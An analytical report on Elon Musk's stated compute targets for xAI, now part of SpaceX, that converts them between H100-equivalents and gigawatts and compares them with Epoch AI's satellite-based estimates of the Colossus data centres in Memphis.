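# Musk's compute targets for xAI, and how they compare with the build-outs of OpenAI, Meta and Google

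## Who is building, and what exactly Musk has promised

xAI is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It develops Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot of the same name, and since February 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. Like its rivals OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Meta and Google, it needs enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and Musk has said several times in public how much the company will have and by when. Those statements use different units, different deadlines and, since the merger, a different company.

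Nearly all of this computing runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs); Google designs its own, the TPU. AI firms use accelerators for training and inference. In training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In inference, the chips run the finished model to answer requests, so the load grows with the number of users and with how long the model runs on each request. Most accelerators can do either job, and companies usually quote one total for both.

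A bare count of chips is a poor measure of that total because chips differ so much. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs* lists Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at about 1,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 700 watts. The B300, from the later Blackwell generation, is about five times as fast and draws 1,400 watts. To add up a mixed fleet, firms can use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit equal to the peak speed of one H100.

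Firms also count in gigawatts (GW), because electricity limits a site as much as chip supply does. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. A gigawatt figure is useful for ordering turbines and cooling equipment, and a firm can give one before choosing its chips, but it doesn't show how fast those chips are. Tom's Hardware calculates that 50 million actual H100s would draw 35 GW. It estimates, based on guesses about Nvidia's Rubin generation, that Rubin chips with the same combined speed would draw a little over 9 GW. (The site gives that combined speed as 50 exaFLOPS, but 50 million chips at 1,000 teraFLOPS each would total 50 zettaFLOPS, a thousand times more.) Musk stated his 2025 target in H100e and his 2026 targets in gigawatts, so comparing them requires an assumption about which chips will use the power.

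### How xAI became part of SpaceX

SpaceX announced its acquisition of xAI on 2 February 2026, according to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026). It filed for a stock-market listing on 20 May. Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026), a summary of that filing, lists three segments: Space, the launch business; Connectivity, the Starlink satellite internet service; and AI, which includes Grok and the social network X. SpaceX went public on 12 June, according to Fortune's technology newsletter (Nusca, 2026). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gives the offer price as $135 a share. SpaceX's net proceeds were about $85.7 billion.

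The listing also changed how Musk makes his promises. In 2025 he made them in one-line posts about a private company. He now speaks on quarterly earnings calls, where analysts can ask what his numbers mean, and SpaceX publishes a quarterly compute figure that can be compared with the last forecast. The company had 1.4 GW of compute capacity at the end of June 2026 and 1.7 GW at the end of September.

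Much of that compute serves other companies. SpaceX rents capacity to Google and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its AI segment, which it now calls "superintelligence", has become its largest business. *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, puts the segment's third-quarter revenue at $7.56 billion, about 52% of the company's total, and attributes its growth mainly to new cloud contracts, the purchase of the coding-tool maker Cursor and wider use of Grok.

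### The targets in Musk's words

Musk made the first three long-range promises on X. In July 2025 he said xAI's goal was "50 million in units of H100 equivalent-AI compute", with much better power efficiency than the H100, "online within 5 years". In August, in a post quoted by the investment site Barchart, he wrote that on further thought the 50 million figure was "about right. Eventually, billions". On 24 December he replied to someone who had called xAI the best team to join. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else* quotes the reply in full: "xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else combined in <5 years".

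The gigawatt targets come from two earnings calls. SpaceX (2026) published an official transcript of the 4 August 2026 call. For the 20 October call, the investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected the English wording from several transcripts, and 金融界 published a Chinese translation of Musk's opening remarks.

| Date | Quantity and unit | Deadline | Whose compute | Stated confidence |
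|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 50 million H100e | July 2030 | xAI | A "goal" |
| August 2025 | 50 million H100e, then "billions" | August 2030 if the five years restart; none for the billions | Not named | "About right" |
| 24 December 2025 | More than "everyone else combined"; no unit | Before 24 December 2030 | xAI | A flat "will" |
| 4 August 2026 | Closer to 10 GW than 5 GW in total | End of 2027 | SpaceX | "May, let's say" |
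| 20 October 2026 | 10 GW added during 2027 | End of 2027 | SpaceX | "Highly confident" |
| 20 October 2026 | At least 13 GW in total | End of 2027 | SpaceX | "Surprised" if less |
| 20 October 2026 | More than 20 GW in total | End of 2027 | SpaceX | "A small possibility" |

The deadlines are easy to work out. Five years from July 2025 is July 2030, and the later posts move that date by a few months at most. SpaceX will report on its gigawatt targets at the end of 2027, which is 29 months into the original 60-month term, or about half-way.

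Musk's most firmly worded claim, about having more compute than everyone else combined, is also the hardest to check. It requires over half of the world's AI compute, so the outcome depends on what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese firms buy as well as on what SpaceX builds. Fifty million H100e would be enough only if the rest of the world had less than 50 million. Tom's Hardware called it conceivable that xAI could become the largest single AI company within five years, but unlikely that it could outdo the whole industry. That seems a fair reading of Musk's claim, which he made in a one-line reply to a compliment.

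Musk's August 2026 statement is loose. He first said that SpaceX expected to end 2026 with over 2 GW, then that the total a year later would probably be "several times higher", and finally put it at "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5". Taken literally, the last phrase means anything above 7.5 GW.

Eleven weeks later the figure was 13 GW. Musk reached it by adding 10 GW to a forecast fleet of "roughly 3 gigawatts" at the end of 2026, which he qualified as perhaps 2.5 to 3. Starting from 2.5 GW gives a total of only 12.5 GW, so meeting the 13 GW floor requires either the full 3 GW by the end of 2026 or slightly more than 10 GW of additions. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* referred in November to "the existing 3 GW", but the latest reported figure was then 1.7 GW. SpaceX added 0.3 GW in the third quarter of 2026. Adding 10 GW in a year means an average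 of 2.5 GW a quarter, more than eight times as fast.

In *Elon Is Doing It Again* (2026), Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis take the revised estimate of about 13 GW as the amount SpaceX will add in 2027, and compare it to all the data-centre capacity Google has built since 1999. The English wording allows this, since Musk spoke of being surprised "if we brought on less than 13 gigawatts". But the figure is better read as a total, because he had just added 10 to about 3, and the Chinese translation opens the 13 GW sentence with "in other words". Reading it as an addition would put SpaceX at 15.5 to 16 GW at the end of 2027, which overstates the promise by the size of the whole 2026 fleet.

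### What "online" means, and whose compute it is

Musk has not defined "online" in any of these statements. A chip might count as online when it is installed in a rack, when it first has power and cooling, or when it starts doing useful work. These dates can be months apart at a site still under construction.

The gigawatt targets at least have a company definition. SpaceX reports "nameplate compute", which is the number of GPUs installed at the end of the quarter multiplied by the power each one draws "all-in". Cape Fear Advisors notes from the company's second-quarter report that the measure excludes cooling, power losses and other site load. SpaceX cautioned in its listing documents, quoted in the news article *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* (2026), that the figure "reflects installed capacity and does not represent actual power consumption or utilization".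 A chip that is installed but waiting for electricity therefore counts in full, so SpaceX could accurately report 13 GW of nameplate compute on 31 December 2027 with part of the fleet switched off.

Musk may not always have this measure in mind. In August the Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas asked him to confirm the target as "10 GW of nameplate compute", and Musk answered without accepting or correcting the term. Nameplate compute is still the sensible measure, because SpaceX publishes it every quarter and used it to report its own progress on both calls.

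The H100e target is looser. The unit refers to peak speed, the rate a chip reaches when every part of it is busy, and real workloads run well below that. Musk did not say which numerical precision he was counting in either, and the number of H100-equivalents in a newer chip can change with the precision. He could therefore reach 50 million on a generous count well before reaching it on a strict one. (As for the "billions", with no deadline attached there is nothing to score.)

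It is even harder to tell who is meant to own the 50 million. In July 2025 Musk called the figure "the xAI goal", but the August post names no owner. One passage in Barchart's article treats the figure as hardware that the whole global industry might assemble, while another treats it as Musk's own planned purchase and prices 50 million H100s at $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Only the July wording ties the goal to a particular company, xAI, which is now a segment of SpaceX. Nobody mentioned the figure on the August 2026 call, so whether SpaceX has inherited the promise can only be inferred. It seems reasonable to hold Musk to it, since he made it and still runs the business.

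Musk told analysts in August to expect perhaps 10% of SpaceX's compute to go to training Grok, and far more to go to inference or to paying customers. On a fleet of 13 GW, that 10% is 1.3 GW, slightly less than everything SpaceX had installed in June 2026. SemiAnalysis, in estimating the company's future revenue, assumed that SpaceX would earn money on half of the compute it adds in 2027. A target for the compute SpaceX builds is therefore very different from a target for the compute its own AI researchers can use. When Musk spoke in 2025 of compute xAI would "have", most readers would have understood something closer to the second. SpaceX also leases some of its equipment, so "have" need not mean "own". It plans to start launching computing satellites in 2027, which may or may not count towards these totals.

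### The 20-gigawatt power plan

A second figure from the earnings calls, 20 GW, refers to power plants, cooling and electrical equipment. It is easily mistaken for a compute target because Musk gave it when Jonas asked how sure he was of permits, chips and turbines for the 10 GW of compute. Musk said that SpaceX was aiming to "far exceed that gigawatt number in terms of power online" and tentatively targeted 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027. He immediately added that he did not expect to reach it. SpaceX would line up 20 GW of projects, but he expected about a quarter to run late, leaving close to 15 GW ready.

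New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*, written for the energy industry, distinguished the power plan from the compute target and explained that they differ because GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them, so SpaceX would rather have spare power than chips it can't run.

The power figure also has to be larger because cooling, conversion losses and other site load typically add 20 to 50% to what the computing hardware draws. At that rate, 13 GW of nameplate compute needs 15.6 to 19.5 GW for the whole site. The 15 GW of power that Musk expected in August would run 10 to 12.5 GW of compute, which fits what he was promising at the time but falls short of what he promised in October.

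Musk's plan grew in October. His August figure was a total to be online by the end of 2027, whereas he now spoke of adding 20 GW of power and cooling during that year, which he called difficult but not impossible. In the same remarks, he mentioned a "non-zero" chance of more than 20 GW of compute, but the two figures don't quite fit together. If site overhead takes its usual share, 20 GW of new power supports 13 to 17 GW of new compute. With the 2.5 to 3 GW already installed, the total comes to just under 20 GW at best. Exceeding 20 GW would require every power project to finish on time and a little more power besides, unless Musk was measuring the 20 GW at the chips and excluding overhead.

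### Where the transcripts of the October call disagree

SpaceX livestreamed the October call on X (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*), and several outlets published transcripts. Cape Fear Advisors compared three of them and found two discrepancies, both about the pace of building in late 2026.

The three transcripts differ on two figures. The first is the number of chips SpaceX is bringing online each month. In his opening remarks, Musk puts it at about 200,000 GB300s (a Blackwell product) in all three transcripts and in the Chinese translation. In his later answer to a JPMorgan analyst, the number is 220,000 in two transcripts and 20,000 in the third. The second figure is the chief financial officer's forecast of nameplate compute for the end of October, which is 2.2 GW in two transcripts and nearly 2 GW in the third.

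Cape Fear Advisors resolved the first discrepancy by calculating how much power the processors would need. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each, 200,000 to 220,000 processors a month would add 0.28 to 0.44 GW. Twenty thousand would add at most 0.04 GW, far too little for either version of the October forecast, so that figure is almost certainly a transcription error. The second discrepancy is harder to resolve. Adding a month at the stated pace to the 1.7 GW of 30 September gives 1.98 to 2.14 GW, which fits "nearly 2" somewhat better than 2.2. The recording on X is the primary source for both figures.

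The translation also slightly changes the tone of the main promise. In the English transcripts, Musk is "highly confident" of adding 10 GW in 2027, but the Chinese phrase in 金融界 is closer to "quite confident".

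## Converting between chips, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Converting a target between H100e and gigawatts requires knowing how fast each chip model runs and how much power it needs when it is running in a data centre.

### The formula

The number of H100-equivalents in a fleet is

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{speed of each chip}}{\text{speed of one H100}}$$

The total for a mixed fleet is the sum of this calculation's results for each chip model. Speed here means peak floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), and one petaFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of how it sizes data centres, puts the H100 at 1.979 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic.

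Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that, 3.958 petaFLOPS. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when half the values in a table are zeros in a fixed pattern. Few real models meet that condition. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that programmers mostly ignored the feature because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate. Epoch AI therefore halves any speed quoted with sparsity to get what engineers call the dense speed.

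Comparing one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed makes the first chip look twice as fast as it is. Tom's Hardware lists the B300 at 5 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 10 in 8-bit, next to dense figures for the H100. Epoch AI's counts imply that the B300 reaches about 5 petaFLOPS in 8-bit, which makes it about two and a half times as fast as an H100, rather than the five times implied by Tom's Hardware's figures.

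For example, the first part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest data centre, in Memphis, has about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 megawatts (MW) of "compute power", according to the company's listing documents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts these processors as 278,000 H100e, or 2.53 per processor.

That count depends on what "a GB200" means. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two GPUs, so 110,000 of them could mean 220,000 GPUs, or 556,000 H100e. But Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean single GPUs, and the power figure confirms that reading here. If 220,000 GPUs shared 210 MW, each would get 955 watts, less than the 1,200 watts that SemiAnalysis gives for the chip alone. With 110,000 GPUs, each would get 1,909 watts, which leaves a reasonable amount for the rest of the server.

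### How the number format changes the answer

Chips can store a model's numbers with more or fewer binary digits. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can multiply more of them per second. Halving the length usually doubles the speed, and if that held for every chip, the choice of format would not affect the formula's result. It makes no difference for the GB200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

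For Vera Rubin, the generation SpaceX plans to use next, the conversion to H100-equivalents depends on numerical precision. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia gave Rubin 40% more processing units than the GB200, ran them 25% faster and doubled the width of their multiplying circuits, which together make it 3.5 times as fast. But Nvidia widened the circuits only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so Rubin is about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

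The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the table uses its 8-bit speed, which is its fastest, for 4-bit comparisons. Rubin's speeds are Nvidia's published figures.

| Number format | H100, petaFLOPS | GB200, petaFLOPS | Rubin, petaFLOPS | One GB200 in H100e | One Rubin in H100e | Rubins in 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 12.4 million |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 | 5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 5.7 million |
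| 4-bit, dense | 1.98 (8-bit) | 10 | 35 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 2.8 million |
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 1.98 (8-bit) | 20 | 50 | 10.1 | 25.3 | 2.0 million |

So meeting the same promise could take 2 million Rubins or more than 12 million. The bottom row is the least reliable because Rubin's 50 petaFLOPS relies on a new circuit that detects and skips zeros as the data passes through, so the speed depends on how many zeros the data contains. Chu and colleagues expect this circuit to be used more than the old kind of sparsity, but also report that many engineers doubt it will work well.

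Dense 8-bit speed is the best default. Epoch AI uses it in *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold, because it believes that leading labs now train in 8-bit and that 8-bit is also common for inference. The stricter 16-bit count is also defensible, since Musk didn't specify a format and Tom's Hardware, reporting his post in July 2025, called 16-bit formats the most popular for training. The rest of this section uses 8-bit unless otherwise noted.

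### Fifty million H100e in gigawatts

A chip's rated power covers the chip alone. The server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking, which raise the total by a factor of 1.53 for a GB200, according to Epoch AI. Switches and management computers outside the servers add another 14%, bringing the total to what is called IT power. Cooling and electrical losses add about 40% more at a typical site. The combined factor is 2.44, so a 1,200-watt chip needs about 2.9 kilowatts of facility power.

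People often quote gigawatt figures without specifying which of these stages they include. The 35 GW for 50 million H100s, for instance, covers only the chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its data on GPU clusters, multiplies H100 chip power by 1.82 to account for servers, switches and storage, which brings the total to 64 GW before cooling.

50 million H100e is about 20 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI currently puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW of IT power, and at that ratio 50 million H100e would need about 42 GW. Scaling up the site's first 110,000 GB200s instead gives 43 GW. Both are about a third less than the 64 GW that is the comparable figure for H100s. Comparing them with the 35 GW figure for H100s would wrongly suggest that Blackwell is less efficient.

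Estimating Rubin's power draw takes more guesswork, because nobody has yet published measurements from a large site. Each chip equals 8.84 H100e, so the target would take 5.65 million chips. Nvidia offers two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts per chip. At 1,800 watts, the chips alone would draw 10 GW, and IT power would be about 18 GW if Rubin's overheads resemble the GB200's. The 2,300-watt setting raises a whole rack's draw by about 20%, according to Chu and colleagues, which would bring IT power to 21 GW.

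Nvidia's own planning figure of 40,000 Rubins for a 100 MW site gives a lower total of 14 GW for the whole target. But that density depends on MaxLPS, a power-management system that, according to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power. Without that 40%, the target would need 20 GW, which is within the range from the chip ratings. It is also unclear from Nvidia's specification whether the 100 MW includes cooling. Until someone runs a large Rubin site, 18 to 21 GW is the safer estimate.

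| Chip | Chips needed | Chips alone | IT power | Facility power, at 40% extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50 million | 35 GW | 64 GW | 89 GW |
| GB200 | 20 million | 24 GW | 42–43 GW | 59–60 GW |
| Rubin, 1,800 watts | 5.7 million | 10 GW | 18 GW | 25 GW |
| Rubin, 2,300 watts | 5.7 million | 13 GW | 21 GW | 30 GW |

These figures replace the July 2025 estimate by Tom's Hardware of a little over 9 GW for Rubin. The site assumed that 16-bit speed would keep doubling with each product and reach 9.6 petaFLOPS with Rubin, but the actual chip reaches 4. By the same 16-bit measure, the target takes 12.4 million Rubins. The chips alone would draw 22 GW, and total IT power would be at least 39 GW.

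### Exa or zetta

TechRadar's *Elon Musk says xAI will have 50 million 'H100 equivalent' Nvidia GPUs* repeated the 50 exaFLOPS that Tom's Hardware gave in place of 50 zettaFLOPS. An exaFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and a zettaFLOPS is 10<sup>21</sup>. (The correct total of 50 zettaFLOPS is for 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit it is 99, which is why a FLOPS figure needs its number format beside it.)

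Fifty exaFLOPS is the computing power of 50,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware itself reported that xAI was already running 200,000 H100s and H200s at its first Memphis site when Musk posted, so xAI would already have had four times the computing power of such a target. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would reach 20 zettaFLOPS with two million chips and 9 GW of power. Musk's 50 million H100e would have two and a half times that computing power.

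The error is only in the label. Both articles say that about 650,000 of Nvidia's future Feynman Ultra chips would be enough, and that number is based on the correct total. If the total were 50 exaFLOPS, each chip would need less than a tenth of the speed of an H100. But the estimate relies on the same doubling assumption that failed for Rubin, and it would require each Feynman Ultra to be 19 times as fast as a Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic.

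### What the unit leaves out

Peak speed and memory both affect how much work a chip gets through. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, as the think tank IFP points out, so it counts as exactly one H100e. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and the H200 can read its memory 43% faster. This matters most when a model is writing a reply. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory. When few users share the chips, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic.

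Memory has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed between the H100 and Rubin. A fleet of 5.65 million Rubins would match 50 million H100s in 8-bit arithmetic but have only about 41% of their total memory and 65% of their total memory bandwidth.

Networking, by contrast, can make H100e understate the output of newer chips. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks where fast links join 72 GPUs, whereas its older H200 systems join eight, and a large model runs much better when it can spread across many closely linked chips. By peak 8-bit speed, the GB300 should do about 1.4 times as much work per megawatt as the H200. In tests on a coding workload with the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, Nvidia measured up to 15 times as much. That is the most favourable result, but even a fraction of that gain would far exceed what H100e implies.

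The same arithmetic predicts a gain of 2.1 to 2.5 times per megawatt for Rubin over the GB300. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared their own GB300 benchmarks with the cloud company CoreWeave's results from a pre-production Rubin rack. Rubin produced nearly twice as much text per megawatt when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as much at around 200. H100e was therefore a fair guide to the gain at ordinary reply speeds but a poor one for fast replies. Some of the agreement at ordinary speeds may be luck, because CoreWeave ran its test in 4-bit.

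Software also changes the result. Rubin's lead over GB200s running their 2025 software peaked at about tenfold, at 150 tokens a second. Ibarra and colleagues consider newer results the fairer baseline, because a year of programming work had made the same GB200s faster. The GB200's H100e rating stayed at 2.53 despite that speedup.

Epoch AI has introduced a second measure, an Inference Performance Index that takes in memory and the links between chips. *AI chips* reports a result from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. If that is right, a count in H100e understates how quickly companies' capacity to serve customers is growing.

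A total in H100-equivalents also leaves out model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. The Information described an internal memo that put xAI's utilisation at about 11% when the company had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival firm told the publication that most competitors struggled to get past 40%, and called 11% appallingly low. At 11%, 500,000 GPUs do about as much useful arithmetic as 140,000 at 40%. That difference can be larger than the gain from a whole new chip generation.

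### Which conversion to use

A target in H100e gets easier to meet as chips improve. Moving from H100s to Rubins cuts the IT power needed for 50 million H100e by about two thirds. It should cut the cost of the chips by a similar share, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time.

The exception is a new chip that improves something other than 8-bit speed, such as the GB300. It is 50% faster than the GB200 in dense 4-bit arithmetic but no faster in 8-bit, and it draws about 5% more power in SpaceX's clusters, so it is slightly worse for Musk's 2025 target.

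A target in gigawatts fixes the amount of power, and better chips provide more compute within it. Ten gigawatts of IT power is about 8 million H100e with H100s, 12 million with Blackwell and 23 to 28 million with Rubin. Any conversion of SpaceX's 2027 target therefore depends heavily on the mix of chips. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, written after the August call, noted that the company hadn't said how much of the expansion would be Rubin.

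The best way to judge whether Musk reaches 50 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by July 2030 is to list the installed chips by model and apply the dense 8-bit ratios, with a 16-bit total alongside as the strict version. The 16-bit total can be less than half the 8-bit one. For example, 10 GW of Rubins is 23 to 28 million H100e in 8-bit but only 11 to 13 million in 16-bit. Converting gigawatts to H100e is a fallback for when the company gives only a power figure.

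Facility power is the right measure for questions about turbines and grid connections. Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, so facility power overstates the electricity a site will use over a year. Measured output per megawatt on a similar workload is better than a count of H100e for estimating how many customers a fleet can serve. For training, H100e is a reasonable start if the utilisation is known.

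SpaceX's nameplate compute is somewhere between server power and IT power, which differ by about 14%, depending on whether "all-in" includes the switches outside the servers. The figure also depends on Rubin's power limit, which the owner can change in software. If SpaceX rated its Rubins at 2,300 watts instead of 1,800, the same chips would count for about 20% more gigawatts, with a much smaller gain in speed.

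## Measuring what has been built in Memphis

SpaceX's two big computing sites are in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus, now usually called Colossus 1, opened in 2024 in a converted factory. Colossus 2 followed in 2025, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses that name for its data centres in both Memphis and Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi. SpaceX publishes a single compute total for the whole company each quarter, while Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates the compute at individual sites.

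### How Epoch AI sizes a data centre

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%, so a company may well have large sites that aren't on it.

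The next step is to count the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building can't run more hardware than it can cool. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans takes commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better. Epoch AI's analysts record the type of cooling unit, the number of units and the number and size of the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these into a capacity for each unit, and then

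$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead is there because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, unless it has better information about the site.

At a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But the model depends on analysts identifying the equipment correctly. Its first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 GW because the analysts had used the formula for evaporative cooling towers on air-cooled condensers.

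Epoch AI then checks the result against documents. Air-quality permits list the capacities of backup generators and gas turbines, although the largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup than they would need at full load. Company filings sometimes give the number of chips, which Epoch AI multiplies by the server power per chip and then by 1.14 to account for switches and other IT equipment. It trusts this result more than the one based on cooling. The sources often disagree. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six of them gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

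When nobody has published a chip count, Epoch AI estimates one from IT power. It guesses the chip model from what the owner has recently bought, assuming that chips come into use about three months after they are sold. It estimates the cost at a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. SpaceX says in its prospectus that building Colossus 2 cost considerably less per megawatt than industry benchmarks, so the $12 billion may be too high for Memphis.

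Epoch AI says about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, this leaves about a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside the range of roughly 700 to 1,400 MW. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the model may be somewhat less accurate on new sites.

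### The growth of Colossus 2

The table combines Epoch AI's dated record of Colossus 2 with its latest estimate. The November cost applies the flat rate to that estimate.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | H100e | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing begins | None | None | None |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers in place, enough for about 200 MW | None yet | None yet | None yet |
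| 19 October 2025 | First cluster, about 110,000 GB200s | 239 MW | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | Second cluster, 110,000 GB300s | 490 MW | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 220,000 more GB300s | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| Late November 2026 | Latest estimate | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | About $47 billion |
| 25 February 2027 | Projection, with a third building complete | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | $58.0 billion |

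Epoch AI's October 2025 figure is based on the 210 MW of "compute power" reported in SpaceX's prospectus. Epoch takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers, and multiplying it by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. The chillers visible six weeks earlier could support 84% of that, which is reasonable agreement for an estimate based on counting cooling units.

The first three estimates all start from SpaceX's own numbers, so they aren't independent of the company. For June, Epoch AI used the prospectus's description of the next expansion, "over 400 additional megawatts", and judged from images that SpaceX had finished the work. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment on site could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below the 946 MW estimate. The differences are well within the method's error, but an estimate based only on the equipment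 would have been somewhat lower.

Epoch AI's August projection for February 2027 also depends on equipment that was not on site at the time. The planned cooling arrays would bring the site's cooling capacity to only about 1,390 MW, so SpaceX would need mobile coolers to support 1.5 GW.

SpaceX says it brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, but the images show land clearing starting about 233 days before Epoch AI's date for that cluster. SpaceX presumably counted from a later stage of the work.

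### SpaceX's own figure

Nameplate compute, which counts installed GPUs by their all-in power draw and excludes cooling, has more than quadrupled since mid-2025.

| Date | Nameplate compute |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 0.4 GW |
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW |

Bavto (2026), writing for the data-centre directory Baxtel, compiled the figures up to June 2026 from the August earnings call. He pointed out that nobody on the call defined the term or explained how it related to IT power. *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the September figure and the chief financial officer's forecast that the total would approach 2 GW by the end of October and reach 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year. This report supports the lower of the two October forecasts in the competing transcripts.

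SpaceX seems to have used three names for the same quantity. The prospectus gives about 1.0 GW of "compute power" for Colossus 1 and 2 together, with more power available for running the data centres. SpaceX's (2026) fact sheet for its stock-market listing gives "1GW+" as of 31 March under the label "Nameplate Compute Draw". "Draw" is a poor word for it, since SpaceX doesn't measure the electricity that the chips actually use. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists expanding nameplate compute and obtaining sufficient power as separate uncertainties.

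### Reconciling the two

Comparing Epoch AI's estimates with the company total requires a figure for Colossus 1. The simplest source is SpaceX's total of 0.4 GW for mid-2025. Colossus 2 had no working chips then, so nearly all of that capacity was probably at Colossus 1.

A chip count gives a slightly lower figure than SpaceX's 0.4 GW. Bavto puts Colossus 1 at over 220,000 GPUs, most of them probably the H100s and H200s that xAI was running there in July 2025. At about 1.27 kilowatts each, including servers and switches, 220,000 would need 0.28 GW. Rounding could explain part of the difference, since SpaceX's figure might be 0.35 GW rounded up, and any Blackwell chips at the site would explain more. Colossus 1 is therefore between 0.3 and 0.4 GW. The table uses 0.4, following SpaceX's count.

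| Date | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2, IT power | Sum | Nameplate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 0.4 GW | 0.49 GW | 0.89 GW | 1.0 GW |
| End of June 2026 | 0.4 GW | 0.95 GW | 1.35 GW | 1.4 GW |
| End of September 2026 | 0.4 GW | 0.95 GW | 1.35 GW | 1.7 GW |

The June figures agree to within rounding. The 0.11 GW gap in March is probably because SpaceX counts chips when they are installed, while Epoch AI waits for signs that a cluster is operating. About 50,000 GB300s from the next expansion, installed by March, would be enough to explain the gap.

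The much larger gap in September looks like a delay in Epoch AI's data. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the mid-June estimate, and ranked it behind Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. Later that month the estimate rose by 300 MW, and Colossus 2 moved into first place. If SpaceX had already installed those 300 MW by the end of September, the sum for that date would be 1.65 GW, close to the company's figure of 1.7 GW.

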